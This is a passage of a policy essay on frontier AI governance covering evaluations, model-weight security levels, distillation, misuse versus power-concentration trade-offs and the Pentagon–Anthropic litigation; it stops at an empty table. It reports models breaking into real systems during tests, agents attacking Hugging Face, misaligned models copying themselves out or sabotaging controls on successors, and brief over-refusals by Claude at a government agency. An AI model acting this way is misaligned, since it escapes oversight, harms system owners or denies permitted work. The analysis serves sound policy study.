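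Some people may distrust even independent evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds and publishing their disagreements, as the forum recommends, would help reduce this distrust and make the result less likely to depend on one group's blind spots.

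### Tests that mislead or cause harm

When a model passes a test, people can become less careful than if it had never been tested. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Uuk and colleagues add that for the most dangerous tendencies, a fully realistic test may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, nobody should let a model try to copy itself across the real internet to see whether it would. The best response to these problems is to be strict about what a pass means. An auditor can report that a company followed its rules, or that a model failed to do something in a given number of attempts, without certifying that the model is safe.

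Tests can also help companies build the abilities being tested. A good hacking test shows engineers where a model is weak, and a company can then train it on similar tasks. This risk is greater for hacking and automated research, which companies have commercial reasons to improve, than for weapons biology. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping tasks private and publishing only results. This also prevents companies from training a model to pass, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the test was any good.

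The most embarrassing objection to evaluations comes from the incidents of 2026, when models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to make AI safer. Outside evaluators were involved in some of these failures. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner, and AISI's incident happened in a government's own test. AISI then stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, then resumed most of its work around the start of October. These changes are sensible, but for about two months Britain had less information about the models' most dangerous skills. Secure testing is expensive, and evaluators that can't afford it should not test models' hacking skills.

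### One budget or several?

Evaluators need some of the same things whatever the threat: secure computers, access to models, engineers who can run them, and protection from interference. Uuk and colleagues note that tests of persuasion and of a model's ability to copy itself are relevant to both loss of control and misuse.

Evaluations for different threats can share facilities, but each threat needs its own specialists. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year the shared facilities cost $40 million and a specialist programme for each threat costs $30 million. Testing for misuse alone would cost $70 million, and adding misalignment would cost only $30 million more. An agency with $100 million would get good value from covering both, but would have nothing left to investigate concentrated power.

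General evaluation infrastructure is close to a no-regret investment, but the specialist programmes compete for money. Misuse tests are likely to get the most because they give the clearest results. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence, but they also warn that loss of control may look less well supported than simpler risks even when it is as dangerous. An agency that funds tests according to the strength of their evidence will spend least on the threats it understands least. It would do better to set aside money for research into better propensity tests and for at least one trial audit of who uses a company's strongest internal models.

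## Does securing model weights serve both misuse and race concerns?

A company's tests, safeguards and audits apply only to the copies of a model that it controls. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the filters that block dangerous requests or the monitoring that might reveal an attack, and can retrain it to stop refusing such requests. The company can't recall the stolen copy.

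Stealing a model can also be far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

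People who fear terrorists and people who fear a hostile state therefore both have a strong reason to want companies to protect their weights.

### Five levels of security

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. The report defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

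| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centres, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
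| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while the text it produces takes up very little. A thief with a connection of one gigabit a second could copy two terabytes of weights in under five hours. If the hardware allowed only one megabit a second, copying them would take about six months, and the security team would have a good chance of noticing. RAND's experts disagreed about whether companies could impose such limits without hindering legitimate use.

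They disagreed even more about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The SL5 Task Force, an industry group, is trying to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The group wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which means preparing the buildings and chips years ahead.

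### Where the leading developers stand

The leading companies are probably at about SL3, according to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, and this fits what Anthropic has published about itself. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that a second employee must approve access. It said the controls were meant to stop most non-state attackers, and that stopping sophisticated insiders or states would take more investment than it had made. By August it said that no frontier developer could keep out such attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Fist and colleagues agree that well-resourced states can currently steal weights.

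Even SL3 may be generous, because it is supposed to cover insiders. According to the version history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic changed a footnote in May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders from its security standard, which had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company was still falling short, because it had promised to resist corporate spies, which would include those at the cloud companies whose machines hold its weights. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, since the August risk report redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls it listed.

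A thief may not need the weights to use a model. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was then open only to selected partners. They had access for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had accessed the weights, but it had still seriously failed to control who used one of the world's most dangerous models.

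### Misuse

Theft of model weights by criminals is dangerous mainly because the thieves might publish them. A gang could use stolen weights privately to commit more cyberattacks, but publishing them would give the same abilities to every other gang and to anyone trying to build a biological weapon. For this reason, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an assessment of several developers' safety claims, considers SL3 appropriate for the models of its time.

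A state is less likely to publish a stolen model, since it would lose its advantage. But it could use the model in its own cyberattacks, and criminals might steal the model again if the state guards it less carefully than the developer did. Protecting against theft by states requires at least SL4.

Weight security doesn't stop a customer who tricks a model into helping with an attack, but it becomes more important as companies get better at stopping such customers. As Anthropic's August report points out, tighter identity checks and better filters make the legitimate routes to a model harder for an attacker to use, which makes theft more attractive by comparison. A company that improved its filters but neglected weight security could shift the risk to theft instead of reducing it.

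### Race concerns

A Chinese company that stole the best American model could immediately erase the US lead of about eight months, even if the US kept its advantage in chips. But the company would gain only that model, and the American developer, which would still have its staff and computers, could soon be ahead again with its next one.

That recovery becomes less certain once a model can do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to develop its successors. The SL5 Task Force therefore lists a company approaching fully automated research as a primary use case for its standard.

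The techniques behind a model are worth stealing as well as its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that these techniques are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on some of them in a brief conversation. A rival could therefore catch up considerably without stealing the weights.

For people who fear the race itself, the effect of better security is less clear. A developer confident in its lead can spend a few months on safety tests, and a government can more safely agree to slow down if it doesn't expect the other side to steal its model weights. But the leader may use the extra time to move further ahead, and a rival that can no longer rely on spying may spend more on its own models or try sabotage. There is little evidence on which effects would be larger, and the answer probably depends on whether the two governments are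 talking to each other.

Competition also discourages companies from improving their security. If full protection against theft delayed the leading developer by three months, its lead would shrink from eight months to five. Judged by the lead alone, the protection would be worthwhile only if the chance of theft without it were above 37.5%. The company itself has even less reason to accept the delay, because its American competitors would gain three months on it whether or not anyone tried to steal its weights.

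*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says that real assurance would take SL5, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because less careful companies would overtake it. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the industry, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on it. But Anthropic says in the policy that it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally". A common legal minimum would remove this problem among American companies, but not between the US and China.

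### Misalignment

A misaligned model trying to copy itself to an outside server has to overcome much the same obstacles as a spy, including limits on outgoing traffic that impede the transfer of terabytes of data and a rule that two people must approve access. Thiergart and colleagues say the defences against states and misaligned models overlap substantially, though their first draft has no measures specifically for misaligned models.

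Securing a model's weights would not stop the model from doing harm from the computers it already runs on. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over the internet, and protecting their weights from theft would not have prevented that. Cutting the whole network off from the internet might have, and Fist and colleagues recommend testing future models inside highly secure facilities partly for this reason. Even in such a facility, a model that helps write the company's code could sabotage research or weaken the controls on its successors.

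*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests giving the strongest protection first to risky internal models, including versions with their safeguards removed for testing and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave. This is sensible because such models can be more dangerous than public ones and, with no customers to serve, are easier to isolate.

### Power concentration

For those worried about secret loyalties in AI models, the benefits of securing weights depend on whom the security is meant to stop. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to the low tens. Reducing access from three hundred people to thirty would leave fewer potential thieves, but also fewer people who might notice that someone had given a model a secret loyalty.

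The public already can't use some of the strongest models. Anthropic doesn't plan to release an internal model it calls Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Strict security would help a company keep such a model private, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to learn what the company was doing with it.

Good controls on insiders, however, can protect against a coup as well as theft. If nobody can copy or retrain a model without a second person's approval, an executive can't secretly make a private version. Anthropic's recommendation for the industry covers insiders up to and including the chief executive, as someone worried about concentrated power should want. That standard is hard to meet because the chief executive can usually replace whoever is supposed to refuse. An independent board or outside auditor would need to know when that happened.

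The connection with governments is harder to manage, because government involvement would help keep out foreign spies but also bring the most powerful models closer to the agencies best placed to misuse them. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough for SL5, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Fist and colleagues want the FBI, NSA and CIA to help companies resist foreign spies, and want the government to build a secure data centre to which companies could transfer very sensitive weights if necessary.

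AI companies' ties with the military are already growing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic offers a version of Claude for national security work that refuses fewer sensitive requests. Anthropic said in February that this version ran on secret and top-secret government networks, and that it did not monitor how people used the model there. The lack of monitoring is understandable, but it means that security can hide how a model is used even from the company that made it.

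In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign country trying to avoid detection. It warns that a company's weights will be much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services conduct operations at home. Encryption won't help much if the government can order the company to hand over the key.

### Getting the abilities without the weights

If other developers are close behind, security can only delay the spread of an ability. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the frontier by about eight months, according to Fist and colleagues. They expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Once a comparable model is free to download, protecting the original does very little to prevent misuse.

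Eight months can still be valuable for patching software, if somebody warns the companies that maintain it, but it is much less useful against biological weapons because those defences take longer to prepare. Whether governments should restrict the publication of weights is a separate question, with much larger consequences for who holds power.

Open release matters less to people who worry about a hostile state. In its position on open weights, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Securing American model weights would help against such a model only if China needed to steal something to build it.

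Distillation is a more direct way around weight security. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model through ordinary access and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is imperfect, but the developer avoids some of the most expensive parts of training and never needs the stronger model's weights.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July talks as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters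 that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap with China had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead, nearly doubling it. If the estimate is even roughly right, a company could secure its weights perfectly and still lose almost half its potential lead to distillation. However, the industry has an interest in the answer, and the disagreement in the Reuters report is another reason to treat the estimate cautiously.

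Defences against distillation attacks are still immature. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make a model significantly better at coding, hacking or biology. To make this harder, it shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and has a smaller model paraphrase some of what the main model writes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these defences by training models on the altered transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

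### What the law requires

The state transparency laws mostly let each company decide how well to protect its weights, as long as it publishes its approach. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had already published frameworks, which commit them to protecting weights against increasingly capable thieves as their models become more dangerous. But "appropriate" security could mean SL2 at one company and SL4 at another.

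A company that signs the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside groups that don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat. The company judges whether it should expect an attack by a state. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download.

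The FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives would likewise make developers publish a framework describing how they secure their weights. It would also direct the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Officials might be able to use this power to set a common standard, though the bill doesn't mention RAND's levels.

Most checks on the security of model weights have to happen in private. Anthropic omits details of its current protections from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) and gives the full version to its board and all full-time employees. The government would learn much more from an outside auditor with permission to try to steal the weights than from either version.

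### Speed, money and openness

Good security is inconvenient. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity much more than the levels below it. Under the SL5 draft, each store of weights would have to stay in one building, and staff would have to carry large transfers between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could slow ordinary research and make it infeasible to train a model across several sites.

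Cost is a smaller problem for the leading developers. Fist and colleagues cite RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a trial data centre that could run models at SL4 or SL5, and $277–345 million for a full-sized one. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026. But the FRONTIER Act's requirements would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For a company that had just reached the spending threshold, $300 million would be 30% of its AI spending over those three years. Legislators could avoid shutting out smaller companies by tying the strictest rules to how dangerous a model is, or by letting several companies share a secure facility.

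Securing weights would also restrict academic and independent researchers. People who study what happens inside a model often need its weights, and under the SL5 draft they would have to work inside the most restricted part of the network. A company could let them run approved experiments there without letting them take a copy, but the company would then decide which experiments to approve. Publicly funded access, with an outside panel choosing the projects, would be fairer.

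### How much security is no-regret?

Securing model weights to SL3, including against a company's own executives, is very nearly a no-regret measure. It reduces the danger from criminals, makes it harder for a model to copy itself out, and limits what a single insider can do with the model. The companies are supposed to meet SL3 already, so the most useful next step is to have someone independent check whether they do.

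SL4 for the strongest internal models also looks worthwhile to people worried about misuse, misalignment or a Chinese lead, provided that all the leading companies have to adopt it together. Someone worried about concentrated power could reasonably support it too, but should ask that companies tell outsiders which models they protect this way and let an auditor see who uses them and for what, including any government users.

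Preparing for SL5 is easier to defend than adopting it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* presents a national programme as a way to give the government and industry the option of protecting models from the most capable states if that becomes strategically important. Much of the preparation would be useful even if SL5 is never adopted, since better chips and tested facilities would strengthen SL4. Adopting SL5 would mean a much closer partnership between AI companies and the security services, and whether that is wise depends on who runs both.

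The answer would also change with the gap between the best models and those anyone can download. If the gap shrank from eight months to one, expensive security would delay misuse very little. If it grew to two years, stolen weights would be far more valuable and the case for protecting them much stronger, but the few people who controlled the best models would also have them for two years before anyone else had anything comparable.

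## Which policies help against misuse but worsen the concentration of power?

Policies against misuse often keep dangerous models away from outsiders, which leaves those models with the companies and governments that already have them. Such a policy helps if the threat is a terrorist, but it makes things worse if the threat is the company or government that controls the model, because it gives them more power to do harm. In the invented payoff table, for example, access limits scored 8 against misuse and −4 on power concentration. DNA screening doesn't have this drawback because it gives nobody that kind of power.

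### Few hands or many

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for keeping superintelligence in few hands in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take charge of building it within a few years, and thought this was right because start-ups could not protect their secrets from China. He also argued that a chief executive with a private superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas American checks and balances have been used to restrain presidents and generals for two centuries.

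In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are less confident in those checks. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to stage a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. Dictators today need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the state, and those people can refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do their work would no longer need their cooperation. Aschenbrenner agrees with Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that a small group could use AI to seize power, but disagrees with them about whether the checks on a government would survive once it needed fewer people to carry out its orders.

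Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that keeping AI in few hands would even prevent misuse, since nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they recommend resilience instead, which spreads defences across society. They think governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience because it requires better everyday policymaking, and because officials find it easier to justify intervening in a few AI companies than in society at large. They warn that neglecting resilience will force governments into more burdensome and less effective measures.

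Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reached a similar view in 2023, which he called "defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as air filtration and secure software. An air filter removes a virus whoever made it, and nobody can use it to seize power. But putting filters in enough buildings takes years, and a model that helps people make the virus may arrive sooner. Someone who agrees with Buterin may still want restrictions during those years.

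### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. Blocking publication of a model that would help someone build a biological weapon protects people directly, at least until a developer abroad publishes an equivalent.

People who fear concentrated power see an open model as a protection, because no company or official can switch it off or watch what people ask it. The export-control letter that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026 could not have stopped them from using a model already on their own computers. Outside researchers can also study published weights for signs of a secret loyalty.

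However, open weights do little to limit a company whose private models are far ahead, and someone with a hundred thousand chips can do much more with the same weights than someone with one chip. Open release protects less well against a tyrant than against a monopoly, because a police state can also download the model and use it to read its citizens' messages, unrestricted by any supplier's terms of service.

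In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them, while keeping the ability to act later. Models have become much more capable since then, so restrictions on some of them may now be justified. Restricting only models that tests show would substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction would keep most of the benefits of openness. Developers could sometimes still publish a version trained without the dangerous biology data. Banning all open models above a certain size would be much harder to defend, since it would mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

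### Approval and vetted access

If developers need government approval before releasing a model, officials can stop the release of a dangerous one. They can also refuse approval to a company that has annoyed them, or ask for favours in return for granting it. The risk of such abuse is greatest when the law lets officials refuse for vague reasons such as "national security". If the law instead lists the tests a model must pass and sets a deadline for the decision, a company that officials treat unfairly can show it.

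Requiring approval also doesn't stop the company from using the model internally while it waits. If approval takes three months, everyone else falls three months further behind the company and any officials with early access.

Reserving a model for vetted users is a milder restriction. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave defenders time to patch their software before any wider release. But whoever chooses the users also decides who gets the advantage. According to news reports cited in the Anthropic litigation, the agencies that began deploying Mythos included the National Security Agency, which defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones.

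*AI-enabled coups* recommends sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, which is compatible with vetting users if enough different groups are approved. A company that gives a powerful model to the executive branch could also give it to Congress's auditors, the courts' technical staff and several independent research groups, none of which is likely to build a biological weapon. Each extra user adds some risk of theft, but giving access to a few hundred well-chosen users would be far less risky than open release.

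### A single national project

Of the policies considered here, a single national AI project is the clearest example of one that helps against misuse but worsens the concentration of power. It would have only one set of model weights to guard and no domestic competition pushing it to cut corners. But it would also give one chain of command exclusive use of the country's most capable AI. Its leaders could hide the AI's capabilities from outsiders, and employees who objected would have no competing laboratory to join.

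Merging AI companies into one national project may not be the best protection against misuse, because a spy or disloyal employee would need access to only one place to steal the country's best model. Aschenbrenner might reply that private companies are worse at keeping spies out. That is probably true today, but governments can help companies with security without merging them.

### Monitoring users and chips

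AI companies can check their customers' identities and keep records of what they ask. This helps to catch someone who spends weeks asking how to make a pathogen more infectious. But most of the people flagged by a filter on these records will be innocent. Suppose that 10 of a model's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that the filter catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 9 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Someone then has to look through their conversations, and a government that obtained the records could search them for critics or journalists' sources. Companies can reduce this danger by deleting most records quickly and requiring a warrant for the rest, though investigators would then lose some evidence of attacks planned over many months.

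Monitoring large clusters of chips covers the organisations that can afford them, so it could reveal a secret training run by a company or an army. That would help against both misuse and a coup. But if officials inspect everyone's chips except the government's, the government gains an advantage over everyone else. A remote off switch is more dangerous, since whoever holds it can shut down a rival's chips.

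Buterin has proposed an emergency switch that would be harder to abuse. Industrial AI chips would need new authorisation every week from several international bodies, and each authorisation would cover every chip. The bodies could only stop all the chips or none, so they could not use the switch to favour a particular company or country. They also could not use it to stop only a single criminal group.

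| Policy | Against an outsider | If the controller is the danger | Does the effect reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on open weights | Prevent unmonitored use without safeguards | Leave people dependent on models others can withdraw | Partly; a narrow limit does less harm |
| Approval before release | Can stop a dangerous release | Officials can punish companies or demand favours | Yes, if officials have wide discretion |
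| Vetted access | Gives defenders a head start | Lets a few people choose who gets the advantage | Depends on who is on the list |
| Single national project | Leaves fewer places to guard | Gives one chain of command the best AI | Yes, strongly |
| Monitoring users | Can catch an attacker early | Can expose critics and sources | Yes, without strict limits |
| Monitoring large chip clusters | Can reveal secret training | Can reveal the controller's own training too | Not if the government's chips are included |

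### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop limits on how the military could use its models. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

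In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from government work. Hegseth also warned that the Pentagon might instead treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

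Anthropic refused publicly. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning, the under secretary who had written the main memo justifying the designation emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said, "I think we are very close here."

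The government mainly argued that the military can't depend on a supplier that decides which lawful missions its product will perform. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disputed whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing overseas operation. Officials feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to suit its own moral views. Hegseth accused "unelected tech executives" of seeking a veto over military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more moderate version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, and accepts that national security must not end judicial review.

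Anthropic replied that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company, and had offered to help it switch, but objected to a penalty designed for saboteurs. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model the military had already installed, and the military tested each new model before using it. In its briefs, the government repeatedly cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. Groups as different as the American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute and retired military officers supported the company in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

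The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its case depended on a lack of "trust" in the company. Lin also found that the designation did not fit the law behind it, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. According to Lawfare, Congress passed that law after a foreign intelligence service got malware into classified military networks on a USB drive.

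On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's operation. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to include skilful control without any bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deceptive, subversive acts and that the majority's reading would turn enforcing an open contract term into a security risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority left it to the president and the secretary of war to balance the competing risks.

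The different wording of the laws explains part of the conflict, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was punishing criticism, while the appeals court thought the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept an essential contract term. The appeals ruling lets the military keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' military work. Lin ruled against the much wider bans, which covered federal agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

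On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

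### What the case says about state power

Officials can put heavy pressure on a developer without an AI law. They used procurement powers meant to guard against spies and saboteurs, and Anthropic said it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. If the company had also needed a government licence to release its next model, Hegseth could have threatened its entire business.

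But the case does not show that a government can force a developer to comply. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic kept its two limits. The ruling also contains no evidence that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance of Americans. A military can reasonably object when a private company decides which lawful operations the military may carry out, and a company with a real veto over an army would also hold concentrated power.

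*AI-enabled coups* sensibly recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's systems are everywhere. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that refuses to help with something dangerous. At the February meeting, Hegseth pointed out that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. A limit that only one company insists on is therefore unlikely to last unless it becomes an industry standard or, better, a law.

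### When reporting and expertise reverse

Incident reporting and government expertise can also help against misuse while worsening the concentration of power, though the effect is weaker than with a national project. A confidential report on how a model broke into a network helps officials protect other networks. It also shows an intelligence agency how it could use the model, while the public remains uninformed.

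Technical experts can make a government better at coercion. The Pentagon gave its entire rationale in a four-page memo with little technical evidence, and this weakness helped Anthropic in Lin's court. A department with a hundred good AI testers could have written a much more persuasive memo, whatever its motives. An independent agency with the same staff might have undermined the memo by confirming early on that Anthropic could not access models the military had already installed. The effect of hiring testers depends largely on whom they answer to and whether they can publish.

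Reports and tests inform officials, but officials need a separate power, such as export controls, to act on what they learn. Separating the testers from the people who hold those powers made the government's response to Mythos clumsier, but it also gives some protection against abuse. A single agency that could test models, ban them and keep its reasons secret would respond faster but be much more dangerous in the wrong hands.

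### Designs against abuse

Publishing by default would reduce how much the government knows that the public does not. Companies' reports and government orders to developers would be public unless someone gave a specific reason to withhold a passage. Attackers could learn from the reports, which could increase misuse, so companies would need time to fix a weakness before publishing it. Orders are usually safer to publish, because they can include the restriction and the name of the official responsible without describing how to carry out an attack.

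Several overseers are harder to corrupt than one, but they may also block a needed restriction. Suppose an overseer approves 90% of justified emergency restrictions and 30% of abusive ones. If three overseers must all agree, only about 3% of abusive restrictions get through, but the share of justified ones falls to 73%. If two out of three are enough, 22% of abusive restrictions and 97% of justified ones get through, which is better than a single overseer on both counts. This assumes the overseers decide independently, and three officials whom the president can dismiss may behave much like one. Congress could instead divide the decision between an agency, a court and a body that answers to Congress, though more people would then know the secrets involved.

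Whistleblower protection should apply to officials as well as company employees, and should cover reports of secret loyalties and unlawful surveillance, which laws about catastrophic risk may not cover. A whistleblower could reveal how to make a weapon while reporting an abuse. A secure way to report to Congress or an independent inspector would reduce that danger, as long as the people accused don't control it.

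Rules on government use would address Anthropic's concern most directly. If Congress banned AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans, a contract for "all lawful uses" would no longer allow it, whichever company supplied the model. But the ban might also make investigators slower to find someone planning a biological attack. Congress could allow targeted searches with a warrant and a short emergency exception, but it would have to make sure the exception did not become routine.

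Judicial review is the last protection when officials ignore the others, but it can be too slow for an open release, which nobody can reverse. Anthropic sued on March 9, and Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 but did not give a final ruling until late August. For a dangerous model, the law could let a restriction start immediately but expire within weeks unless a court renewed it. This would protect the public without letting officials impose an indefinite ban.

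Judges may still be reluctant to overrule the government in wartime. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation and stressed that the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Both procurement laws allow an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, yet Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. Congress could require officials to show a court evidence of the alternatives they considered before any such order lasts longer than a few weeks.

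## Do measures that serve every camp win wider coalitions?

If a measure helps against several AI threats, more kinds of people have a reason to support it. Advocates of no-regret policies therefore predict that measures like transparency and incident reporting will attract more varied supporters than targeted measures of similar cost. The prediction would be wrong if the supporters all shared one fear, or if targeted measures drew equally varied coalitions. It would be true but not very useful if the coalition broke up whenever somebody had to pay for the measure.

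A measure can also have varied support without having strong support. In the invented payoff table, transparency scored 3 against every threat, while a halt to frontier training scored 12 against misalignment. Suppose people campaign only for measures worth at least 5 to them. Everyone would tell a pollster they favoured transparency, but nobody would campaign for it. People worried about misalignment would campaign hard for the halt.

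### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Both bills covered much the same catastrophes, including weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting on its own. Both required developers to publish a safety plan and protected whistleblowers, but SB 53 left out most of what companies had disliked in SB 1047.

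| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
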